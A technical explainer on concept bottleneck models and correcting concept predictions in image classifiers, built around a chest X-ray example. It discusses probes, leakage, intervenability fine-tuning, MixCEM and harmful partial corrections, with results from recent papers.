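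For such purposes, Pahde and colleagues recommend using the average activations of images with the concept minus the average for images without it. To test this direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in one feature, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of skin, which showed how the feature changed the activations. Across three image collections and every layer they compared, the difference of averages was closer to the direction of that change than the probe's weights were, but the probe's weights were better at detecting whether the feature was present. An engineer may therefore want to use the probe's weights to detect a concept and the difference of averages to edit it.

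The difference of averages can mix concepts that often occur together. If most X-rays with a collapsed lung also contain a drain, the average difference for "visible lung edge" may include the drain. An edit along that difference would then also add some of the drain concept to the activations.

### Readable concepts that play no part in the answer

A probe can even find a concept that the network never learned to use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs with no microscope lens in view, then added a lens to some of the melanoma photographs in the probing set. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the lens, but the more strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in the probing set, the more importance the linear probe assigned to it, up to 12% of the total importance across all concepts and diagnoses.

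This happens because the classifier's activations indicate melanoma, and melanoma is correlated with the lens in the probing set. A probe for the lung's edge could work the same way, by reading the network's estimate that the lung has collapsed. Correcting the "edge" would then raise the collapse score directly. The answer would change in the expected direction, but the correction would be a weak override.

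Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1% of the variation in the classifier's last two layers. In classifiers trained on photographs where the lens did correlate with melanoma, it explained up to 43% of the variation in the final output. Such a check seems worth running before offering doctors a concept to correct, though it also needs labels for the other concepts.

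A probe can be accurate even if the network learned nothing about the concept in training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two known quantities and passed them through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth quantity. The reverse test, predicting the activations from the two quantities, distinguished this network from a trained one. The quantities explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, and over 99% in a network trained under a penalty on large weights. Six widely used image networks scored between these two on tests of this kind.

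The direct way to test whether a concept affects the output is to change the concept and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this in a language model. Removing features that both the probe and the model's behavior depended on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe depended on. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, suggests an intermediate check, which is to alter the input and see whether the same probe still reads the concept correctly. The hospital could digitally add a drain to an X-ray and check that the lung-edge reading doesn't change.

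### Checking what else an edit changes

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested whether edits change the target and leave other things alone. They used BERT, an older language model, and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the missing verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. After each edit to the subject's number, they used separately trained probes to measure completeness and selectivity, each scored from 0 to 1. Completeness is how fully the activations encoded the new number, and selectivity is how little the edit changed the encoded number of the other noun, "keys".

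In the last layer, edits that search for new activations through a non-linear probe, much as Laguna and colleagues' method does, scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity. A simpler linear edit scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. In the first nine of the twelve layers, however, the search-based edits balanced the two better, and no method was reliable at every layer. These figures may not hold for image networks, but the same test can be used on them. After correcting "lung edge", the hospital's engineers can check whether a separate probe for drains gives a different reading.

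An edit can also produce activations that no real image would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle. In real networks, three common editing methods all moved activations away from their natural range.

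An edit that makes activations differ from natural ones does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues show, with small constructed networks, that such an edit can produce the expected answer through a pathway that natural activations never use. It can also change behavior in ways that appear only in situations the tester didn't try. They reduced the problem by adding a training term that penalizes differences between edited and natural activations, and describe this as a first step.

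Laguna and colleagues' edits involve the same trade-off. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed among the natural ones when λ was 0.2, but many lay outside them when λ was 0.4. Larger values made corrections more effective, and the main experiments used 0.8. When the researchers measured distance by angle instead of in a straight line, corrections to an untuned network's answers on animal photographs went from helpful to slightly harmful. A correction may therefore fail as much because of the search settings as because of the network.

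### Measuring whether corrections help

Laguna and colleagues call the average benefit of corrections intervenability. For a network without a concept layer, it is

E[ L(g(z), y) − L(g(z′), y) ]

where y is the true label, L is now the loss on that label, and E is an average over cases and over the corrections someone might make. The first term is the loss before the correction and the second is the loss after it. For the emergency patient, correcting the CBM lowered the loss by about 0.7 nats, while the edit in the two-number example lowers it by only about 0.1. Since intervenability is an average, it can be positive even if some corrections make the answer worse.

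Low intervenability is not always a fault. If the concepts have little to do with the label, a good network should ignore them. If the activations already reflect the concepts almost perfectly, entering the true values adds little.

### Training a network to respond to corrections

Engineers could raise intervenability by training the network to maximize it, but the formula has a loophole. The network would also score better if its uncorrected answers got worse, because that widens the gap. Laguna and colleagues therefore add the ordinary prediction loss to the training goal. With equal weights, the loss before correction cancels out, which leaves the goal of minimizing

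E[ L(g(z′), y) ]

A more general version keeps both terms and minimizes

E[ (1 − β) L(g(z), y) + β L(g(z′), y) ]

with β between 0 and 1. Laguna and colleagues used β = 1 in their experiments, which gives the simpler goal. For each batch of images, the computer sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, finds the edited activations, and adjusts the readout g to predict the label better from them. The first part of the network, h, does not change, so the probe remains valid.

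In the two-number example, this training would probably increase the first weight in v, because the first number now carries reliable information about the lung's edge. If v became (0.8, 1), the same correction would change the output by 1.6 instead of 0.2.

This takes few concept labels. On synthetic data, corrections still had a clear effect after fine-tuning on about 50 labelled examples.

### Results on synthetic data, animals and X-rays

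Laguna and colleagues compared the original network, the fine-tuned one, an ordinary CBM and a post hoc CBM. To make a post hoc CBM, engineers keep the first part of a trained network, turn the probe's concept readings into a bottleneck and train a new predictor on those readings alone. In every test, the computer entered the true concept values from the dataset.

| Data | Untuned network | Fine-tuned network | Converted CBM |
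|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all concepts listed | Improved | Improved about as much as an ordinary CBM | Improved slightly less than the fine-tuned network |
| Synthetic, most concepts missing | Improved | Improved more | Got worse |
| Animal photographs | Improved | Improved more, beyond the ordinary CBM | Improved |
| Chest X-rays, two collections | No improvement | Improved, beyond the ordinary CBM | Little or no improvement, or got worse |

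The animal collection has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. All animals of the same kind have the same concept values, which makes the collection an easy test. In the synthetic data with missing concepts, the models received only 30 of the 120 relevant concepts. Missing concepts can make corrections harmful, as the next section explains. Adding a direct link from the activations to the answer made the converted CBM slightly more accurate but did not make corrections more effective.

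The X-ray results matter most for the hospital. The larger collection, MIMIC-CXR, supplied 54,276 images. The label was whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the 13 concepts included pneumonia, pneumothorax and fracture. Software extracted the label and the concepts from radiologists' reports. Correcting the untuned network didn't improve its answers, even though the probe ranked patients on the concepts about as well as the CBM did, with an average AUROC of 0.743 against 0.744. The CBM did better on a measure more sensitive to rare findings.

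Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not have relied strongly on these concepts. The fine-tuning result supports this. Fine-tuning changed only the readout, not the activations, the probe or the edits, so the earlier corrections must have failed because of how the original readout responded to them. But the new readout was trained on edited activations, many of which may not resemble those of any real X-ray. It may have learned to respond to edits without relying more on the same concepts in ordinary images.

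The label also makes these collections a poor test of whether doctors need concept corrections. A doctor who is sure the patient has pneumonia already knows that the X-ray shows a finding, and can override the answer without correcting any concepts.

Two other ways of using the concept labels worked less well. One trained the network to predict concepts alongside the label, and the other fed the concept values directly into the readout. When concepts were missing from the synthetic data, correcting these networks helped less than correcting the untuned one, or did harm. Evidently, making a network correctable requires training the readout on corrected activations as well as training on concept labels.

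Later medical work has not shown how often such corrections fail. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes ultrasound and chest X-ray models in which changing a concept fixed wrong predictions, including some about ovarian masses. But these models have a concept layer, and the evidence for the corrections comes from selected cases.

### A different model from the one first validated

Fine-tuning changes the network's answers even when nobody corrects anything. On MIMIC-CXR, it raised the AUROC without corrections from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.801 for the converted CBM and 0.765 for the ordinary CBM. The fine-tuned network's probabilities were also better calibrated. On the CUB bird photographs, the fine-tuned network was visibly worse than the original before any corrections. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects and animals, the AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.873.

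A hospital that tested the original network would therefore have to repeat its tests on the fine-tuned one, including those on collapsed lungs without drains, even if the two networks had similar AUROCs.

Because fine-tuning does not change the first part of the network, the hospital could keep both readouts. The original readout would give the initial answer, and the fine-tuned one would run only when a doctor made a correction. The software should also show the fine-tuned readout's answer without the correction. Otherwise, the doctor might think the correction changed the answer when the change came from switching readouts.

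*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar safeguard for models that already have a concept layer. Hoffmann and colleagues freeze a trained CBM and add a small module that turns it into a stochastic CBM, which updates related concepts after each correction. With the module switched off, the model gives the same predictions as before, which they consider valuable when a regulator has already approved the original.

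They tested the module only on the CUB photographs. It took about 12 minutes to train, compared with two hours for the original CBM, and raised accuracy without corrections from 67.4% to 68.4%. It also made corrections more effective. However, a stochastic CBM trained from scratch improved faster over the first few corrections, and a busy doctor is unlikely to make more than a few. Switching the module off restores the approved model's predictions, but the corrected predictions made with it on would need separate tests, with doctors entering the concepts and sometimes getting them wrong.

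## Leakage, missing concepts and unfamiliar inputs

When Laguna and colleagues left most of the concepts out of their synthetic data, entering true values for the remaining ones made the converted CBM less accurate. Since the entered values were correct, the loss of accuracy must have come from losing the predicted scores they replaced. A concept score of 0.6 can carry more information than "probably present", and a correction that sets it to 1 removes that extra information.

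### How a true correction can make the answer worse

Suppose the hospital trains a CBM jointly with only one concept, a visible line near the chest wall. The line may be the edge of a collapsed lung or a harmless fold of skin. A radiologist can tell them apart because blood vessels continue beyond a skin fold and stop at the edge of a collapsed lung, but the concept list does not include the vessels.

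Joint training rewards the encoder for helping the predictor, so the encoder may learn to squeeze the missing fact into the one number it has. Take 100 patients, and suppose the predictor reports a collapse whenever the score is above 0.75:

| Patients | True value of "line" | Encoder's score | Model's answer | Answer after a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with no line | 0 | 0.1 | No collapse | No collapse |
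| 25 with a collapsed lung | 1 | 0.9 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 25 with a skin fold | 1 | 0.6 | No collapse | Collapse |

The model classifies all 100 patients correctly, and every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept also looks perfectly accurate. If a doctor confirms the line in every patient who has one, the model raises false alarms for the 25 patients with skin folds and its accuracy falls to 75%, even though every value the doctor entered is correct.

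Researchers call the extra information in the scores leakage. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) give a likely example in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*. They masked the parts of a hummingbird in a photograph that several concepts describe, and two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong. The model still named the species correctly, so the scores probably carried information about the species that had little to do with the concepts.

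### Measuring leakage

Mutual information makes the definition exact. The entropy of the label, H(Y), is the lowest average log loss anyone can reach without looking at the case. The mutual information I(A; Y) is how much knowing A lowers that loss. In the example, a quarter of the patients have a collapsed lung, so H(Y) is 0.562 nats. Knowing the true value of "line" lowers the loss to 0.347, so the concept carries 0.216 nats about the label. The encoder's score determines the label in every case, so it carries the full 0.562.

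Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ the model's score for it. There are two kinds of leakage:

- **Task leakage:** the score carries more information about the label than the concept does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).
- **Leakage between concepts:** the score carries more information about another concept than the true value does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). If the hospital added "vessels stop at the line" to its list, the old score for "line" would already predict it perfectly.

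Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn both into scores between 0 and 1. Their measure of task leakage for one concept is

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

which is 0.62 for the line. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model learned the concept badly. The measure for a pair of concepts compares the mutual information between their two scores with that between their true values, after dividing each by the geometric mean of the two entropies.

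Parisini and colleagues take the usual view that leakage makes a model respond unpredictably to corrections and hides its reasoning. Their example is a cancer model whose score for a tumor's grade (how aggressive the cells look) also contains information about its stage (how far it has spread). Clinicians define and assess the two separately, so a doctor who corrects the grade could unknowingly erase evidence about the stage.

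A model can have this problem even when its ordinary accuracy is high. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-drawn shapes, and both got essentially every concept and label right. When they replaced all the concept scores with true values, one model stayed as accurate as the concepts allowed, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The two differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Across six synthetic datasets, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with task leakage and 0.48 to 0.86 with leakage between concepts. The correlations were generally weaker where the true concepts were closely related.

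Leakage grew when training gave the concepts little weight and when the scores could take any value instead of staying between 0 and 1. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine.

### Robots with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of leakage, a missing concept or a wrong label. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. They created synthetic data instead, so they could tell the causes of failure apart.

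Their images show two kinds of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents, distinguished by a points rule. Every robot starts at −16.5 points. It gains 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. A robot with a positive total is almost always a Glorp. For example, a robot with three of the six-point features, flat feet and no knees or elbows has 1.5 points and is a Glorp, but with knees it has −1.5 and is a Drent. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the model can detect knees no better than chance.

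Skirzyński and colleagues compared two concept lists. The first has seven concepts from the rule, including whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. The second imitates a list written by annotators who have seen only a limited sample. Robot feet come in ten types, five pointy and five flat, but the second list has a separate concept for each of the six types in the training images. The test images contain all ten types, so for 40% of the test robots every foot concept is correctly labeled "absent", and no concept on the list can record whether the feet are pointy.

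| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain end-to-end network | 88% | Cannot take corrections |
| CBM with the right concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| CBM with the six foot types | 77.6% | 85.7% |

True corrections lifted the CBM's accuracy about four points above the plain network's when the CBM had the right concepts. When it used the six types of foot instead, it stayed about two points below, even after the computer had corrected every concept on the robots where a correction seemed likely to matter. It correctly classified 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. A hospital with a CBM like the second one would get more accurate answers from the plain network, without using its doctors' time for corrections.

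Three models that let extra information from the image reach the predictor also failed to beat the plain network with this list. One was a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector of numbers computed from the image. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on robots with unfamiliar feet, it identified the foot shape from the CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Information about foot shape had leaked into the vectors, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet could hardly use.

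A probabilistic CBM failed for another reason. Correcting a concept in this model inserts a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", and training shapes the two vectors to match the concept detector. Since the detector could not detect knees, the two vectors were nearly identical, and correcting the knees changed almost nothing. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a rule under which 87.5% of robots were Glorps. The probabilistic CBM classified every robot as a Glorp, which gave it 87.5% accuracy, and corrections rarely changed its output. Corrections raised an ordinary CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%. For a rare disease, a model like the probabilistic CBM would look accurate but leave the doctor with almost no way to flag the sick patients.

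### Giving a model its own answers

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so engineers often use other models to do it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three automated versions of the robot task. In the first, CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase, labelled the images using the concept list that includes the six foot types. In another, a language model wrote the concepts, and in the third, CLIP ranked single words. Correcting concepts to their true values lowered the CBM's accuracy in all three versions, from 71.9% to 53.6% in the first.

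To find the reason, they repeated the corrections but entered the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". If the model gave a concept 0.6, the computer entered "present". These entries tell the model nothing new. The table shows how the CBM's accuracy changed, in percentage points, on the robots that received corrections:

| Concepts | Model's own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
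| Right concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Six foot types | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Six foot types, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With automatic concepts, replacing the model's predictions with its own rounded answers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on leakage, which any correction destroys. Rounding could also lower accuracy by discarding useful uncertainty, since it turns 0.55 into a firm "present", but that can't explain why the true values did just as badly. The test needs no expert and almost no extra labelling, so a hospital could run it on any CBM before letting doctors correct it.

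The same thing happened on real images. On skin-lesion photographs, a CBM with concepts labelled by clinicians went from 69.0% to 83.8% after full correction. One with automatic concepts started at 69.7%, dropped to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, and ended at 68.8%. On 25 bird species, in a single training run, the CBM with human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while the automatic one fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. In both cases the automatic CBM scored higher before correction, so comparing only uncorrected scores would have favoured the model that corrections made worse.

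### Which concepts the corrector gets right

In the robot experiment, two correctors with about the same overall accuracy also improved the CBM by very different amounts. One was a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The other was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given a sharper image of each robot and was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given, compared with 11% for the language model's.

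The difference between the expert and the language model came from their answers about knees. The CBM could only guess at this concept, so it needed correction more often than any other, and the language model was also guessing, with 50% accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the results swapped too. With the right concepts and at most one correction per robot, the expert's score fell from 88.6% to 84.0% and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. A hospital should therefore measure how good a doctor is at the findings the model gets wrong before relying on the doctor's corrections.

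Well-meant expert advice can also remove the benefit of corrections. Engineers sometimes restrict a predictor's weights to match domain knowledge, for instance by requiring that a symptom never lower the predicted risk of a disease. An expert might reasonably decide that knees should not count against a robot being a Glorp, since both kinds of robot have knees and the model can't recognize them anyway. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed this rule, training set the weight on knees to zero, although the true weight is negative.

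Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and on test images the restricted model was more accurate than the original before corrections, because it no longer used a feature it could not reliably predict. But full correction added only one or two points to its accuracy, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which was then the more accurate of the two. An ordinary accuracy check, without corrections, would not have revealed this drawback.

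### Sudoku boards and routine checking

The second benchmark concerns routine work that a person would rather hand over. A model classifies pictures of completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. It uses 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model labels a board only when its confidence is high enough to reach 99% accuracy on the boards it labels, and it passes the rest to a person.

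On legible boards, the plain network met this standard for 2.6% and the CBM for 79.8%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each board the CBM had declined to label, the CBM could label 84.0%. Skirzyński and colleagues subtract the average share of concepts that the person checks, which leaves 81.9% of the work saved. With no limit on checking, the CBM labelled 88.5% of boards but saved only 74.5% of the work. The 74.5% figure varied a lot between training runs.

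Small error rates add up when a label depends on many conditions. If each of 27 concepts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 24% of boards contain at least one error. When Skirzyński and colleagues blurred the images, concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, and the share of boards with an error rose from 25% to 59%. The CBM could then label only 58.8% of boards without help.

Having engineers write the Sudoku rule into the CBM also helped. With 30% of the training labels flipped, a CBM with the rule written in lost nothing, one that had to learn the rule lost about five points, and the plain network lost about twenty. A hospital rarely has such a rule, or a list of findings known to be complete. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real tasks that work the same way, such as checking forms for missing sections, but warn that the absolute figures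 may be too optimistic.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage would make most concept-based models useless in practice. A concept list is complete when the image X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Real lists are seldom complete, because nobody can name every relevant feature in advance. A model that uses only the concepts on an incomplete list discards evidence that a plain network would use.

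In the skin-fold example, the line leaves 0.347 nats of uncertainty about the label, which the vessels would resolve. The encoder leaked information about the vessels into the line's score, so the doctor erases it by overwriting that score. If the encoder had put it somewhere else, the doctor could have confirmed the line without losing that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls this harmless leakage benign and gives two conditions for it. Suppose the model's representation of each concept splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it doesn't change. R denotes all the residuals together, and −i means "all concepts except i".

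- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold everything the image says about the label that the concepts leave out.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Once the rest of the representation is known, the correctable part adds as much about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The second condition is meant to keep corrections useful. If the residual in the skin-fold example simply encoded "collapsed lung", confirming the line would be harmless but add nothing.

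To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[ L(f(g(x | C := c)), y) ]

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after the computer has set every concept to its true value, and f is the predictor. The term penalizes wrong labels after full correction. Because the correction sets the line to 1 for both collapsed lungs and skin folds, the model can lower this loss only by keeping the information about the vessels somewhere the correction doesn't overwrite it. Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuning uses the same idea but leaves the encoder fixed, while L_int trains both the encoder and the predictor.

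The main test used the CUB birds with 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled activations to the 22 concepts. When trained with L_int, its species classification accuracy was 73.3% before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little. Corrections helped the hybrid too, and after several it was more accurate than the independent CBM with every concept corrected. Corrections did not improve a hybrid trained without L_int.

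That comparison uses a weak baseline. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), a jointly trained CBM reached 56.5% with the same 22 concepts, and a plain network reached 71.4%. So the hybrid roughly matched a plain network, which is still a good result for a model that people can correct.

### What the bird result leaves open

The result refutes the claim that leakage always spoils corrections. It is more compatible with Parisini and colleagues' findings than the tone of the dispute suggests, because they found their correlations in CBMs that represent each concept as a single number, where a correction has to overwrite any leaked information. L_int can't fully prevent leakage from spoiling corrections in such models. On animal photographs, using 9 of the 85 concepts, it made a jointly trained CBM more accurate before corrections, but the first corrections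 still lowered its accuracy.

The two sides disagree more deeply about explanation. Parisini and colleagues argue that CEMs leak heavily whatever their settings, so a person reading the concepts can't follow the model's reasoning, even if corrections work. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. That reply seems to confuse explaining the species with explaining the model's answer. A CBM without leakage may be a poor guide to the species, but its answer depends only on the listed concepts, so a reader can trace it. The hybrid's answer also depends on 500 unnamed numbers.

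Espinosa Zarlenga shows that the hybrid gives the named concepts sensible weights. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent CBM, about as many as two independent CBMs share. Without L_int, an average of 2.0 matched. But this comparison covers only the largest weights, and hundreds of small ones could together still decide a close case.

Shortcuts are a bigger worry for the hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as a general weakness of neural networks and sets them aside. Yet the sufficiency condition requires the residuals to keep everything that helps predict the label, which includes the chest drain when the training set is full of treated patients. A model could satisfy this condition perfectly and respond well to corrections on the test set while the drain still influenced every prediction.

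Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimizing L_int achieves sufficiency, but the proof assumes that corrections are already localized. The paper argues that training should produce localization because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Its most direct evidence is an experiment on a plain network trained with L_int and no separate concept loss. The network learned to respond to corrections on 22 chosen neurons, which tracked their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

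### Leakage poisoning

Leaked information helps only if it means the same thing in use as it did in training. The robots with unfamiliar feet were one example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a more general one a year before the paper defending leakage, which had the same lead author.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on clean photographs and tested them on copies in which up to 10% of the color values had been replaced by the highest or lowest possible value. People can still recognize the birds in these pictures, so an expert could correct the concepts. But even with every concept corrected, a CEM remained far less accurate on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones. The noise remained in the residual information and kept distorting the answer, a problem they call leakage poisoning.

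An ordinary CBM doesn't have this problem, because each correction replaces a score with the same constant regardless of the image. Once every concept has been corrected, the noisy photograph and the clean one get the same answer. But if the concept list is incomplete, as in the bird example, that answer is often wrong for both.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections. After someone enters true values for some concepts, the model should do at least as well as the best predictor that uses only those values. In the skin-fold example, that minimum is 75%, and a model that scores lower would do better if it ignored the image.

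### A gate on the extra information

Their remedy, MixCEM, lets leaked information through only when the model seems to be on familiar ground. For each concept it learns two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes two residual vectors r(x) from the image. The vector it uses for "present" is

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x)

where c̄⁺ is the fixed vector, p is the model's probability for the concept, and H(p) is the uncertainty of that probability in bits, which runs from 0 to 1. The vector for "absent" works the same way. At a probability of 0.99, 92% of the residual gets through. At 0.70 it is 12%, and at 0.50 nothing. The model then mixes the two vectors in the proportions p and 1 − p, and a correction sets these proportions to 1 and 0.

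The gate relies on concept predictions becoming less certain on noisy images. Training adds a penalty for wrong labels when the predictor receives only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, so that the model can still make useful predictions with the gate shut. It also drops residuals at random, which keeps the predictor from depending on them too heavily.

On clean images, MixCEM kept most of the benefit of leakage. It was 74.5% accurate with the 22 bird concepts, about the same as a CEM, and 88.7% accurate with 9 animal concepts, against 90.1% for the CEM. Its advantage appeared on altered images:

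- On noisy animal photographs with 9 concepts, corrections brought it to an accuracy up to about 48% better than a CEM's, and 41% better than that of a CEM trained to expect corrections.
- On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than either, with all concepts corrected.
- When the researchers trained models to add handwritten digits and tested them on photographed house numbers, its AUROC after full correction was about 0.31 higher than a CEM's.

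MixCEM also usually met the minimum standard, except on two datasets whose concept labels were unreliable. But the noise still greatly reduced accuracy before anyone made corrections. With 5% of the color values corrupted, uncorrected accuracy on the bird dataset was 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM.

The gate also depends on the model being unsure when it should be. An X-ray of an emergency patient without a drain is not noisy, so the model may be confident about it. The hospital's CBM gave the emergency patient's lung edge a probability of 0.10. At that value, MixCEM would let through 53% of the residual, including anything the residual had learned from drains. Tests on bird photographs provide some encouraging evidence. Each species had a typical background in training and a different one in testing. With 22 concepts, all corrected, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than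 the CEM trained to expect corrections. With the complete list of concepts and no corrections, however, a probabilistic CBM did better than MixCEM.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If an image is so degraded that the expert can't make out a concept, nobody can correct it, and some of the poisoned information may still get through. If the list of concepts is incomplete, corrections don't always restore the accuracy the model had on clean images. When the gate blocks the residual, it blocks information about the vessels beyond the line along with the noise. A doctor who can see those vessels still has nowhere to enter them, and has to override the answer for that patient.

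## Partial corrections and how to tell whether they help

Adding the vessels to the concept list would give the doctor somewhere to enter them, but the doctor could then correct one mistake and leave a related one in place. Suppose the hospital's model has two concepts. Concept a is a line near the chest wall, and concept b is blood vessels that continue past the line, which suggest a skin fold. The predictor computes the score

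2a − 2b + 0.5

and reports a collapsed lung when the score is positive. One patient with a collapsed lung is lying flat, so the air has collected at the front of the chest and the X-ray shows neither a line nor vessels beyond one (a = b = 0). The model mistakes a crease in the bedsheet for a skin fold and reports both (a = b = 1). The two mistakes cancel out, and the diagnosis is right.

| What the doctor corrects | a | b | Score | Probability of collapse | Loss |
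|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Only the line | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Only the vessels | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

If a doctor sees that there is no line and corrects only that entry, the model's right answer becomes wrong. The model is now given no line but vessels continuing past one, a combination no real X-ray can show. This happens even though the correction was true and the concept list omits nothing the doctor wanted to enter.

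### How often partial corrections do harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines harm as the average loss after someone enters true values for a set of concepts, minus the average loss before. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every concept, and partial harm is the harm from correcting only some. Partial harm matters more in practice because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

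They measured both on the CUB bird photographs, using models with extra unlabelled activations and 80 lists of 50 concepts each. For each list they tried the same 512 random orders of correction. An order counts as a harmful path if the average loss rises above its starting level at any point before the last correction.

Some of the models were trained with L_int, the loss term that penalizes wrong labels after full correction. This reduced the average harm from full correction from 0.0198 nats to −0.0019, so full correction now helped on average. Yet 91.2% of the orders were still harmful paths. In a simulation with five known concepts, 84% of orders were harmful when training used no protection. Harmful paths were more common when the label depended more on facts missing from the concept list.

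The 91.2% includes every rise above a hundred-millionth of a nat, so it makes the harm seem worse than it is. The largest partial harm along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054 nats, under 1% of the loss that similar bird models have before any correction. But these are averages over all test photographs, and a small average can include some badly damaged predictions.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily as the computer corrected more groups of concepts in random order. Accuracy can rise this way even if many individual orders of correction make predictions worse at some intermediate step.

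Verghese and colleagues also proved that the two conditions proposed for benign leakage do not rule out harm. Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed them, is a coauthor. In the proof, the model's extra activations record whether a hidden fact matches the model's own value for a concept. Suppose there are vessels and the model wrongly reports a line. The extra activations record "same", so the predictor correctly concludes that there are vessels. When the doctor changes the line to "absent", the activations still record "same", so the predictor now concludes that there are no vessels.

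If the model gets the concept wrong in 1% of cases, and the hidden fact counts ten times as much toward the answer, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. This constructed example doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

### Updating what the doctor left alone

One remedy is to update the related concepts after each correction, so that removing the line also makes the vessels less likely. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its model reached 96.9% accuracy on CUB after five corrections, compared with 87.5% for a stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a CBM that changes only the corrected concepts. But on two collections of small photographs, the stochastic CBM's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections. According to the paper, correcting a concept whose prediction was very uncertain makes this model shift the other concepts by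 a large amount, which can move them in the wrong direction.

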